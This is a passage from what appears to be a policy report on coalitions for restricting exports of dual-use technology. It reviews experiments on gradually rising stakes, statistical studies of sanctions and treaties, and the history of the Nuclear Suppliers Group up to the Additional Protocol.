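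Starting with D and E would cover most of the production, but the rule would be shallow, and a four-vote requirement for changing it could then keep it that way. One way to avoid this is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. If C, D and E start at 6 and A and B then join, A, B and C could raise the rule to just under 8 with the three votes needed to tighten it, and it would stay there because loosening it would take four. D and E would probably foresee this and refuse to found a group on those terms.

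A capable outsider creates a different problem, because it can replace what the members stop supplying. In Gilligan's four-state treaty, the members cut their combined pollution from 4 to about 1.5 while the outsider stays at 2, so the total falls from 6 to about 3.5. The outsider stays at 2 because, under Gilligan's loss function, its best level is the same whatever the others do. He notes that with other functions states might raise their levels when others cut theirs, as exporters often do. If the outsider could make up the whole cut, the total would return to 6, and the members would have lost their sales for nothing. Argentina undermined the American grain embargo in this way. Different limits for different members carry the same risk, because a buyer can turn to the supplier with the most generous limit.

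Gilligan's point about ratification suggests a partial remedy. Treaties usually come into force only after a substantial number of states have ratified them, and negotiators choose that number. A dual-use agreement could instead require ratification by states that account for, say, 90 percent of production. Early signatories would then give up no sales while a large producer remained outside, and each large producer would know that its refusal would block the agreement for everyone. This would recreate the condition that made Gilligan's heavy polluter sign, but it would also let a large producer hold out for larger concessions.

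Clubs have trouble finding benefits to reserve for their members. They can't exclude outsiders from the security benefit. In Gilligan's example, a state has only one stockpile of biological weapons, so its disarmament protects members and outsiders alike. The obvious benefit to reserve is easier access to the restricted technology, but every state that joins to get it adds another place where someone could misuse or re-export the technology. Other rewards, such as market access or money, avoid this problem, but someone has to pay for them.

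A lock-in rule protects a rule's text but doesn't update it as the technology changes. If producers develop new models that an export list doesn't cover, a rule that began at a depth of 9 may have a real depth of only 5 a few years later. Suppose A to E then vote on an update, with four votes required. E is content with 5, so the other four must all agree, and D, which prefers 6, will reject a depth of 7 or more. The group can therefore restore only part of the lost depth. Under the consensus rule that the four supplier groups use, E alone could block any update.

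## Laboratory experiments on small first requests

Lead states choose when to ask, which makes the historical record hard to interpret. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some groups to start with a small request. Economists have used such experiments to test the idea, found in Watson's models, that partnerships do better when the stakes start low. Psychologists have run similar experiments on strangers, varying the size of the first request instead of the stakes.

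### Projects that need every member

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had students at a Beijing university play a twelve-period game in groups of four. In each period, every player received 20 points and decided whether to put a required stake into a joint project. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake. At a stake of 14, a player finished the period with 34 points if the project succeeded, 20 after holding back, and 6 after contributing when someone else didn't.

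The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of three sequences of stakes. Some groups played for 14 points throughout. Others played for 2 points for six periods and then jumped to 14. The rest started at 2 points and went up by 2 each period. From period seven on, every group played for 14 points. In the last period, the project succeeded in 61.1 percent of the groups whose stake rose gradually, 33.3 percent of those whose stake jumped, and 16.7 percent of those that had played for 14 points throughout.

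Each path had only about 18 groups, so these percentages correspond to roughly 11, 6 and 3 successes. If the path made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the slow rise and the constant high stake would appear less than once in a hundred tries, and a gap as large as the one between the slow rise and the jump about once in eleven. Results from the last period alone therefore support starting low and rising slowly much more strongly against a high first stake than against a late jump.

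A player who cares only about average earnings should pay in whenever the chance that all three others will do so is above one half, which means each must be about 79 percent likely to pay if they decide independently. That threshold is the same at 2 points as at 14, so it is a little surprising that the path matters. A slow rise must therefore work mainly by changing what players expect of one another, and Ye and colleagues found that behaviour fitted a model in which players learn about the others from past results. A group that has just succeeded at 12 points has good reason to expect success at 14. Success at 2 points is much weaker evidence, because someone willing to risk 2 points may not be willing to risk 14.

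The experimenters then reshuffled the players into new groups. Players from the slow path were 12.2 percentage points more likely than the others to contribute at first, but they stopped when their new partners did not reward them for it. If governments behave similarly, a state with a good experience in one supplier group may bring some goodwill to the next, but soon lose it if the other members do not reward it.

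The slow path in this experiment followed a fixed timetable. In *Overcoming coordination failure using a mechanism based on gradualism and endogeneity*, Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu (2016) instead raised the target only after a group had met the current one and lowered it after a failure. According to the project's entry in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, this combination worked well. A coalition that copied it would make its next demand only after members had met the last one, and would sometimes have to ask for less.

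### Growing the group instead of the stake

A coalition can also start small by having few members. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earns more when the group's lowest number is higher, but a player earns less for choosing above it. Each player earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

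Pairs of players usually settle on 7, but large groups almost never do. In all five of Weber's groups that began with twelve members, the lowest number fell to 1. In twelve other sessions, Weber started with a pair and added players, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine of these sessions, newcomers had seen the group's results from every earlier period. By the time these nine groups reached twelve members, three had stayed at 7, three had fallen to 1, and three were in between. In the other three sessions, newcomers waited in another room and didn't know the group's results, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

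Growth therefore helped, but far from reliably, and only when new members knew what the old ones had been doing. In a separate experiment, Weber let one player decide when to enlarge the group. All four players in this role enlarged it too fast, and performance dropped. Two of them started over more slowly and got twelve people to coordinate at 6 and 7.

In one session, the players noticed that the lowest number fell by one whenever someone joined. Several then began lowering their own choices in advance, which made the pattern continue. Similarly, members of a coalition whose rules have weakened with each enlargement could relax their controls before the next newcomer has done anything, and an outside observer might attribute this to fatigue.

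Weber's players had to stay in their group. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players of a similar game leave their groups and merge them. In most communities, small groups grew into large ones that coordinated well, and the small groups seem to have set the standard for those who joined later. But the game rewarded size, so a player who left a large group gave up some of that reward. Exit is a more serious threat when a state can gain more outside the coalition than in it.

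### Games in which cheating pays

No player in these games could profit by holding back while the others did their part. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player earns more by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play a two-round prisoner's dilemma with each of 20 partners. In each round a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake over the two rounds was fixed, and the computer varied the share left for the second.

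Joint earnings were highest, averaging 32.7 points, when 60 percent of the stakes were in the second round. They averaged 31.2 points with an even split and about 25 when all the stakes were in a single round. Joint earnings would have been 60 if both players had always cooperated and 20 if neither ever had, so even the best split achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

First-round cooperation rose steadily as more of the stakes moved to the second round, from 17 percent of choices when the second round held a tenth of the total to 78 percent when it held nine tenths. Second-round cooperation fell from 38 percent to 8 percent over the same range. Among games with stakes in both rounds, there were 232 in which both players cooperated in the first round. In the second round, both cooperated again in only 26 of these games, and both cheated in 127. Many of the players who cooperated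 at first were waiting for the larger prize, as a patient cheat does in Watson's models.

Players may get more out of a small start when they choose it themselves. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, repeated the game but asked both partners how they wanted to divide the stakes, and used one of the two answers at random. The share of players who put larger stakes in the second round than in the first rose from an average of 36 percent in the first six games to 54 percent in the last six. In the second half of the sessions, pairs who played with a fairly balanced division earned about 19 percent more than pairs who were assigned the same division by the computer. This may be partly because cooperative people choose balanced divisions, but Andreoni and colleagues also found signs that players treated a partner's choice as information about what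 the partner would do. Coalition partners could similarly reveal more about themselves by proposing a timetable than by receiving one from the lead state.

### Commitments that can only go up

Agreements between governments often require commitments to increase over time. The Paris climate agreement, for example, requires each country's new pledge to go further than its last. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, tested this kind of rule on 340 people in Magdeburg, Germany. Groups of four played five-period games in which each member had 100 points a period to keep or put into a common fund. Every point in the fund was worth 1 to each member. The cost of giving a point rose with the amount given, from about 0.4 for the first to about 4 for the ninetieth. A selfish player would give 15 points a period, but the group would earn the most if everyone gave 90.

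In the first set of groups, members could give whatever they liked in each period. In the second, no member could give less than in the period before, and in the third, members had to give more each time. The table shows where the groups' giving fell between the selfish level (0 percent) and the best level (100 percent).

| Rule | First period | Last period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 49% | 29% | 40% |
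| May not fall | 11% | 32% | 22% |
| Must rise | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Contributions rose under the escalating rules, but they started so low that the groups contributed much less in total than groups that chose freely. Players held back at first because every point they gave committed them to giving as much or more later, whether or not the others did their share. Countries in the trade models also save concessions for later rounds, but the players' motive seems to have been fear of exploitation. Each group played the five-period game five times. Under the two escalating rules, people who had given more than their partners in one game gave less in the next, while under free choice the same experience made almost no difference. Between the first game and the fifth, average contributions fell from 35 to 10 percent in groups whose contributions had to rise during each game, and from 47 to 34 percent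 in groups that chose freely.

The result also fits Lockwood and Thomas's point that a little reversibility helps. But Gallier and Sturm describe two earlier experiments, from 1992 and 2001, in which a ban on lowering pledges raised contributions. In those experiments, players adjusted their pledges in real time, only the final pledge counted, and each period started afresh, so a cautious player could raise a pledge slightly, see what happened and stop. The two findings are compatible if the ban helps within a single negotiation but does harm when it carries over from one review to the next.

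Alt, Kesternich and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect*, again found that a rule against reducing contributions was harmful, but that it worked better when combined with a binding minimum for the whole group. A non-binding minimum did not improve cooperation, because once some members fell short of it, others who had begun by cooperating cut their own contributions. These results suggest the same remedy as the ratification thresholds in arms treaties, which is to set a minimum for everyone before asking anyone to do more.

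### Gradual demands and sudden rewards

Side payments can also come all at once or gradually. Offerman and van der Veen (2015), in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, subsidized players' contributions to a public good and varied how fast the subsidy rose. Raising it to an intermediate level had a modest effect at either speed. Raising it to a substantial level increased contributions strongly when the rise was quick, but only modestly when it was gradual.

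The experiment tested offers rather than demands, so it doesn't contradict the advantage of raising stakes slowly. It suggests that a lead state could waste money by matching each small demand with a small payment, since a partner might respond more to one large, visible package. No experiment here paired slowly rising demands with a sudden reward, so whether that combination would work is a guess.

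### Asking twice

Psychologists have studied successive requests since the 1960s, mostly by asking members of the public for favours. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives in California and asked to send five or six men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who received only the large request. In a second experiment, 76 percent of people who had earlier accepted a small road-safety sign agreed to put a large one in their front garden, compared with 17 percent of those who had not been approached before. Psychologists call this use of a small first request the foot-in-the-door technique.

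The door-in-the-face technique puts the large request first. For a 1975 paper on reciprocal concessions, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. When the researchers then asked them to take a group of young people to the zoo for two hours, 50 percent agreed, compared with 17 percent of students who heard only the zoo request. The advantage disappeared when a different person made the second request. Cialdini proposed that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

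Later work has found smaller effects for both techniques. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled 15 years of foot-in-the-door studies and found a weak average effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. In 2012 Thomas Feeley and colleagues pooled 35 years of door-in-the-face studies and found that the technique made people more likely to say yes but did not reliably make them do what they had promised, as a coalition needs its members to do. However, in 2021 Oliver Genschow and colleagues reported that the technique still worked in a direct replication of Cialdini's zoo experiment.

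*When Manipulation Backfires*, a 1999 study by Tanya Chartrand and colleagues, found the closest effect in this literature to partner fatigue. People were less likely to agree to a larger request when the same person had just made a small one than when they heard only the larger request. A lead state that makes successive demands is the same requester each time, so it may do better to wait between demands or let another member propose the next one. By contrast, opening with an excessive demand and then retreating to a smaller one requires the same requester to come back soon.

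### From students to governments

Ye and colleagues' experiment also offers evidence on fatigue from repeated requests. Groups whose stakes rose slowly faced seven different stakes on the way to 14, while groups whose stakes jumped faced two. If every new request added a burden, the groups that jumped should have done better, but they did worse. However, each new stake required only one more click from a player, far less than a new demand requires of a government.

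The players also could not leave the game, and a player who held back stopped the project for all four without earning anything extra. An export ban likewise fails if one large supplier breaks it, but that supplier gains customers, as Argentina did during the grain embargo. If a player who held back while the other three contributed earned 1.5 times the stake, that player would get 3 points instead of 2 at a stake of 2, and 21 instead of 14 at a stake of 14. Holding back would therefore be profitable at every step of a slow rise. Small early stakes could still teach the players about one another, but they would mostly learn that someone cheats.

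Rising stakes benefited these players, as they do in Watson's models. The profit from a successful project grew from 2 points in the first period to 14 in the seventh, so players had a reason to accept each step. Gallier and Sturm's game better matches demands that mostly add to a state's costs, because each further contribution cost its giver more while its benefit to each member stayed the same. Built-in escalation also did the most damage in that game. But even there, the players were equals who had just met, and no lead state could offer a side payment or penalize refusal.

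## Statistical studies of sanctions coalitions and treaties

Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to a slow or a fast series of demands, so outside the laboratory the best substitute is comparing large numbers of real coalitions. Sanctions and treaties provide the most cases. In a sanctions coalition, a lead state asks its partners to cut trade, lending or aid to a target country until that country makes some concession. Much as in an export ban, each partner gives up business that a rival may pick up. But most scholars of sanctions have studied whether the target gave in, and far fewer have studied whether the partners did what they promised, or for how long.

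### What the datasets count

Most early studies use a dataset by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, whose 1990 edition covers sanctions since 1914. They grade other states' cooperation with the lead state as none, minor, modest or significant. Drezner checked these grades against trade figures for 110 episodes. Lead states without partners accounted for 18 percent of the target's trade on average, and coalitions with significant cooperation for 56 percent, so the grades reflect real differences in cooperation. Only 10 episodes were graded significant, and in 61 the lead state had no partners.

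The grades are based on what partners promised at the start, so the grain embargo of 1980 scores fairly high even though every member of that coalition soon gave up.

The larger TIES dataset also includes threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Threats matter because a target that expects sanctions to hurt it may concede early. Of 576 cases that ended in concessions or a negotiated settlement, 262 ended before any sanctions began.

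The rules for counting cases in TIES break up sequences. If a government imposes sanctions over human rights and later threatens more over support for terrorism, TIES has two cases. If a government threatens sanctions and then doesn't mention them for a year, the case closes, and a new threat opens another. A coalition that widened its sanctions four times, each time over a new issue, could appear as five unrelated episodes. This is partly why half of the cases with a known end are recorded as lasting less than a year.

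*The Global Sanctions Data Base* is more recent. Its third release has 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022 and marks each as unilateral or multilateral. One version lists cases, and another lists pairs of sanctioning and sanctioned countries. The second is more useful for studying fatigue because a researcher can follow one partner separately from the rest of its coalition.

### What brings partners in

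*Coercive cooperation* (Martin 1992) is the study closest to the lead state's problem. It combines game theory with statistics on 99 sanctions cases since 1945 and four case studies, including Britain's sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War. Martin concluded that partners cooperate when the lead state's commitment is credible, and that this credibility comes mainly from the involvement of an international institution and the lead state's willingness to bear heavy costs itself.

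This suggests that a lead state should adopt a measure that visibly hurts its own exporters before it asks others to follow. However, a comparison of 99 episodes shows only that costly sanctions and cooperation tend to occur together. It does not show that the lead state accepted its losses first. The correlation probably overstates how much those losses encourage cooperation, because governments accept heavy costs in the disputes that alarm them most, and those disputes often alarm their allies too.

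Martin's finding on costs is less secure than the one on institutions. Drezner estimated the lead state's costs as a share of its national income and found no significant relationship between these costs and cooperation across 115 episodes. The two studies differ in period and method, so Drezner's result doesn't refute Martin's.

When a lead state has no partners in an episode, its allies may have refused or it may never have asked them. A government that takes its case to the United Nations, by contrast, has asked every government there. Some of the apparent effect of institutions on partners' willingness may therefore come from partners having been asked.

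One pattern in TIES has a clearer order in time. TIES coders rated how committed each lead state seemed to its threats. Lead states with moderate or strong average ratings over their last five episodes were more likely to have partners in the next one than states with weak ratings. Among states with weak records, those that belonged to more international organisations were more likely to have partners. This is evidence about the lead state's earlier conduct, not about how much it had already asked of its partners. It supports the worry that partners will be slow to follow a lead state that trades away its own restrictions. But a state that keeps returning to one popular cause would have both a strong record and willing partners, so the pattern may exaggerate the value of a good reputation.

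### When more partners meant less success

By the late 1990s, at least four studies had found that sanctions worked best when the lead state had the least help. Drezner considered several possible reasons. Lead states might seek partners when the target is most stubborn. Coalitions might agree only on a rigid principle and then be unable to compromise. Cooperation might also break down after the coalition reaches agreement, because firms smuggle or governments go back on their word (which he called "backsliding").

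The data gave little support to the first two explanations. Territorial disputes and hostile relations did not predict more cooperation, and appeals to the principle of sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer. Smuggling did not seem decisive either, since the damage to the target rose from about 1 percent of its national income when the lead state acted alone to 3.6 percent with significant cooperation. Drezner reasoned that if the remaining explanation, backsliding, was correct, coalitions backed by an international institution should do well and improvised ones badly, because institutions reassure members that the others will stay, channel side payments to wavering members and give governments political cover at home.

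Drezner's estimates fit this prediction. If unilateral sanctions had an even chance of reaching a given level of success, his coefficients imply that the same sanctions would have about a 5 percent chance with significant cooperation but no institution, and about a 57 percent chance with an institution. These figures hold the damage to the target constant. The chances rise to about 10 and 75 percent after accounting for the greater damage that coalitions did on average.

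The estimates are rough because an institution backed only 24 of the episodes. The harm from improvised cooperation was significant at the 1 percent level on both of Drezner's measures of success, but the offsetting benefit of an institution was significant at the 5 percent level on only one. The evidence against improvised coalitions is therefore stronger than the evidence that an institutional coalition works better than acting alone.

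Drezner inferred the backsliding from the results. He knew how many states had signed up and how much the target conceded, but not when partners left. Backsliding is also different from fatigue. In his account, partners waver because exporters keep pressing to get their market back and because each government fears that others will leave first. A coalition that made a single demand and never raised it could collapse in this way. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare partners that had spent equal time in a coalition but faced different numbers of demands.

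Neither Martin nor Drezner could settle whether an institution's support comes before or after governments decide to cooperate. Martin assumed that it comes before. Drezner described lead states lobbying governments and their representatives in the institution at the same time. In 1993 and 1994, Japan hesitated to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because of embarrassing financial links between Japanese parties and an association of Korean residents. A partner like that needs a mandate before it will join. In other cases, an institution may endorse a coalition because it already looks solid, and the estimates then overstate the endorsement's effect.

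### More senders, more issues

Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan offered another explanation in a 2002 article. They argued that a coalition's effect depends on how many issues it raises with the target. Suppose one member cares about missile tests and another about political prisoners. The target can release the prisoners, satisfy the second member and keep testing. If both members care only about the missiles, the target cannot divide them this way. Miers and Morgan expected coalitions to do better than single states when pursuing one issue, and worse when pursuing several unless an institution held the members to a common position. This suggests that a lead state should be slow to add issues to an informal coalition's demands.

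Navin Bapat and Morgan tested the idea in 2009 on 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 in the first version of TIES. Contrary to the earlier studies, coalitions were more successful than single states on average. The most effective coalitions pursued one issue, or pursued several through an institution. Morgan and colleagues report that, in the extended dataset, targets conceded at least in part in 51 percent of multilateral cases and 31 percent of unilateral ones.

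That gap of 20 percentage points is a simple comparison, and the number of senders alone probably doesn't explain it. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors from earlier research and ran a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target reliably helped both threats and imposed sanctions succeed. Having more than one sender made no systematic difference. Coalitions may thus do better because they more often act through institutions or can inflict more damage.

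Pursuing several issues made threats less likely to succeed but made imposed sanctions more likely to succeed. These results depended on which other factors the analysis included. Bapat and colleagues did not examine combinations such as several issues without an institution, so they did not test Miers and Morgan's main claim.

Selection may explain part of the disagreement between the older and newer studies. In an invented example, half of 200 disputes are easy and half are hard. A single state succeeds in 60 percent of the easy disputes and 20 percent of the hard ones, and a coalition raises either rate by 10 percentage points. If lead states form coalitions in 20 of the easy disputes and 80 of the hard ones, coalitions will succeed 38 percent of the time and single states 52 percent, even though every coalition improved the odds.

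Drezner's data contain a sign of this bias. Cooperation was significantly greater when a third country was helping the target, which makes a dispute harder. He controlled for such help, but other sources of difficulty, such as the target's resolve, are hard to observe. The opposite bias is also possible, because governments may join when a target already looks likely to give in. The raw TIES gap could therefore be too small or too large.

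Studies that count only imposed sanctions make institutions look weaker than they are, because they miss targets that gave in as soon as an institution threatened them. Bapat and colleagues found that side payments and other inducements offered to the target helped threats succeed but had no clear effect once sanctions were in force, perhaps because, here too, the targets that could be won over had already settled.

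Counting senders also treats every additional partner alike. *The value of coalitions*, published in *Economic Policy*, reports simulations in which joint action against Russia reduced coalition members' economic losses, but a full joint embargo on Iranian oil and gas increased them. A new partner may therefore make the next demand easier for existing members to accept in one sector and harder in another.

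These averages may also be out of date, since the TIES figures end in 2005. Peez (2026) writes in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that coordination between the European Union and the United States has become much rarer under the second Trump administration. That drop followed a change of government in the lead state, so it is poor evidence that the partners had tired.

### Which treaties states join

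Treaties should provide more direct evidence on whether demanding more drives members away. The models of membership predict that it drives them away when every member must meet the same standard, and that the effect is much weaker when obligations differ.

Thomas Bernauer and three colleagues tested the supposed trade-off between depth and participation in a 2013 article on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They split depth into several design features. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter states from joining. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, and dispute settlement procedures also seemed to help. This evidence suggests that a coalition could introduce inspections early without losing many members, provided it also offered something in return.

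The inference is weaker than it sounds. Specific obligations can be shallow. A duty to file an emissions report every March, for example, barely changes what a state does. Negotiators also consider who will join when they write a treaty. If they expect an important country to refuse intrusive inspections, they drop or soften them, so the treaties that keep strong inspections are those whose likely members didn't mind them. The estimates therefore understate how much inspections deter states from joining. Estimates of the effect of assistance could be biased either way. Negotiators may offer money because states are reluctant to join, which hides its effect, or donors may fund treaties that already have wide support, which inflates it.

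Deeper agreements also tend to have stronger enforcement. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74 in one set of multilateral environmental agreements, so it is difficult to say how states would react to a coalition that added inspectors without changing its obligations.

Jana von Stein's 2008 study of climate treaties comes closer to examining a sequence of demands. It covers two steps in the same regime, the 1992 UN Framework Convention, which set no binding limits on emissions, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which did. Her explanation centres on screening, in which firm obligations discourage governments from joining if they expect trouble meeting them. A coalition that starts with soft demands may therefore attract many members who were never willing to accept binding ones.

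Kyoto also shows why a count of ratifications is a bad measure of willingness. Only richer countries had binding limits, so most of the states that ratified it gave up little. The United States never ratified it. Months before negotiators finished the text, its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any deal that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The senators objected to the content of the demand, and the one earlier convention, which required little, is unlikely to have made them tired of climate agreements.

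### Agreements that plan for a second round

Barbara Koremenos studied the terms of international agreements rather than who signs them. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. She recorded how long each agreement lasts, how members may withdraw, whether it has escape clauses and how it handles monitoring and disputes.

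Her main argument is that governments choose these clauses to fit the problem they face. When they are unsure how the benefits of an agreement will be divided, they tend to limit its duration so that they can renegotiate once they know more. When they fear a temporary shock, an escape clause lets them suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. For a dual-use technology whose commercial value is hard to forecast, this favours a first agreement that expires on a fixed date over a permanent one.

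Koremenos sampled treaties at random, which avoids a bias toward famous ones, but governments still choose the terms of their treaties. States are likely to insist on an easy exit when they expect to need one, so if agreements with generous withdrawal clauses lost more members, that would not show that the clauses caused the losses. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations and arrangements that are not treaties, such as the four supplier groups.

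### Order in time

Most of these studies compare coalitions that have more partners with those that have fewer, or stricter treaties with laxer ones. The table shows what we can learn from each study about the order of demands.

| Study | Outcome | Information on order |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | Cooperation by other states | Levels only |
| Drezner | Concessions by the target | Partners' initial promises, with no dates of departure |
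| Morgan and colleagues | Concessions by the target | Start and end of each case, but later rounds may count as new cases |
| Bapat and colleagues | Concessions by the target | Threats separated from imposed sanctions |
| Bernauer and colleagues | Treaty membership | Levels only |
| Von Stein | Ratification | Two successive treaties in one regime |
| Koremenos | Clauses in the text | Planned duration and exit, not later conduct |

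None of these studies tests whether partners become less willing to comply as the number of earlier demands grows, or whether gradual escalation holds a coalition together better than a single large package.

A regression that only counted rounds would not fill the gap. *Discriminatory coercion*, a study of bias in EU and US sanctions by Schneider, Weber and Invernizzi, notes that governments widened one set of measures step by step partly because the first reaction had been insufficient. Long sequences therefore tend to occur where the target is stubborn, which makes escalation look ineffective at changing its behaviour. Escalation with partners usually looks more effective than it is, because lead states tend to ask again when they expect agreement.

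A proper test would need data, for each partner and each demand, on when the lead state first raised the demand in private, when the partner accepted or refused, when it complied, what compliance cost it and what it received in return. Researchers could then compare partners, such as founders and late joiners, that faced the same new demand at the same time and at similar cost but had received different numbers of earlier requests.

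## Nuclear, biological and ozone agreements that tightened or stalled

Recently released British files on nuclear exports partly fill the gap left by the statistics, because they show what suppliers asked of one another in private and how each replied. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses them to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group from its origins in 1974 to its overhaul in 1992, including a fourteen-year stall that an outsider could easily mistake for fatigue.

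### Nuclear exports from 1974 to 1992

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members may sell nuclear material and specially designed equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). From 1971, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), suppliers met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle which items the rule covered. France had stayed out of the treaty and would not accept rules tied to it. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built with Canadian and American technology. Henry Kissinger's staff proposed a new group that summer, and the United States kept it small, inviting Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union.

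The seven soon agreed on most of a common text. Buyers had to promise not to make explosives, guard the material and obtain consent before enriching uranium above 20 percent in an imported plant. Suppliers would use restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce bomb material. No supplier had objected to safeguards on the exported items themselves, so these early demands were fairly shallow.

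The most far-reaching demand was for full-scope safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it had built itself. France announced before the talks began that it would refuse. In 1975 British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and two more who would go along if France did. They designed a substitute, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but the Americans doubted France would like it any better. In November 1975 France accepted guidelines that left out the full-scope rule.

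The group grew to fifteen members, met in full in September 1977 and published its rules early the next year. It did not meet in full again until March 1991. According to Hansard (1991), a British minister told Parliament that year that governments had informally discussed further meetings in the meantime.

Stewart attributes the pause mainly to the French refusal and a change in US priorities. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about reprocessing, and France had agreed to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. His administration then moved the subject to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this put off the question of full-scope safeguards. France argued that more meetings would look to developing countries like suppliers ganging up on them. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet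 Union wanted the meetings to continue.

France refused the full-scope rule because it conflicted with French policy, and accepted it in 1991, when it decided to join the NPT and the conflict ended. Some of this does resemble fatigue, since French officials complained in 1975 that they were already departing from de Gaulle's policy, and Washington apparently felt that it had pushed France as far as it could. But France had refused the rule before anyone had asked it for anything else, so fatigue can't explain the refusal.

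The pause in the suppliers' meetings did harm. By 1976 Britain had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. Inverters have many ordinary uses, but some can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The suppliers had discussed such dual-use goods but never seriously negotiated controls on them. Britain restricted its own exports in 1978, by which time Pakistan had working centrifuges, and approached other manufacturing countries one by one. It avoided the group partly because the Soviet Union was a member and might have exploited the issue in Pakistan. Stewart thinks that regular meetings would probably have made the group a key forum for controlling these goods. That is plausible, though Soviet membership might have been as awkward for Britain in 1985 as in 1978.

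After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that Iraq had bought uncontrolled dual-use items and used them to make controlled ones. The group set up a working party in 1991, which met four times in nine months. In Warsaw in April 1992, 27 countries adopted controls on some 65 dual-use items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992). They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety.

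The speed owed much to earlier work. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working party, said that the war won the support needed for early agreement but that the dual-use problem was already familiar. The United States and Germany, among others, already required full-scope safeguards. The Warsaw rule changed little in their own requirements, but it removed the advantage of competitors with looser terms. Members still could not agree to go beyond "restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing, and did not tighten that rule until 2011.

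### The exception for India

The full-scope rule shut India out of most nuclear trade, because India had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. This required an exemption from the suppliers' rules, so the United States, as the lead state, asked its partners to loosen a restriction it had spent years persuading them to adopt.

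The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported that almost half the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group proposed about 50 amendments to the exemption for India in August 2008 (WILPF 2008). According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, six smaller states, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another nuclear weapon. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied governments by telephone throughout the meeting. The group approved the exemption by consensus on 6 September, though one diplomat said that many members "felt pressured to some extent".

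In return, India promised to place its civilian plants under safeguards, align its export controls with the group's and continue its moratorium on testing. Under the text reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), members will meet if any of them thinks that circumstances require it. Because the group decides by consensus, a single member could then prevent the others from ending the trade, which makes the 2008 exception as hard to withdraw as the 1992 rule was to weaken. The group has continued to grow, reaching 48 governments by May 2026.

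### From standard safeguards to the Additional Protocol

Iraq's programme also exposed a weakness in standard safeguards, which check the nuclear material and facilities that a state declares. Iraq had hidden much of its work elsewhere. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must report research related to the fuel cycle, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. They must also give inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones. Inspectors receive visas valid for at least a year, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). Each state decides whether to sign.

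According to Carnegie Endowment (2012), 115 states had an Additional Protocol in force by April 2012. The IAEA counted 144 by June 2025. Adoption slowed from nearly eight states a year to little more than two. States may have grown weary, but adoption also slows when the most willing states sign first. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists 47 states that had standard safeguards but no protocol in force at the end of 2024. Many of them have little or no nuclear material, so the protocol has never been urgent for them.

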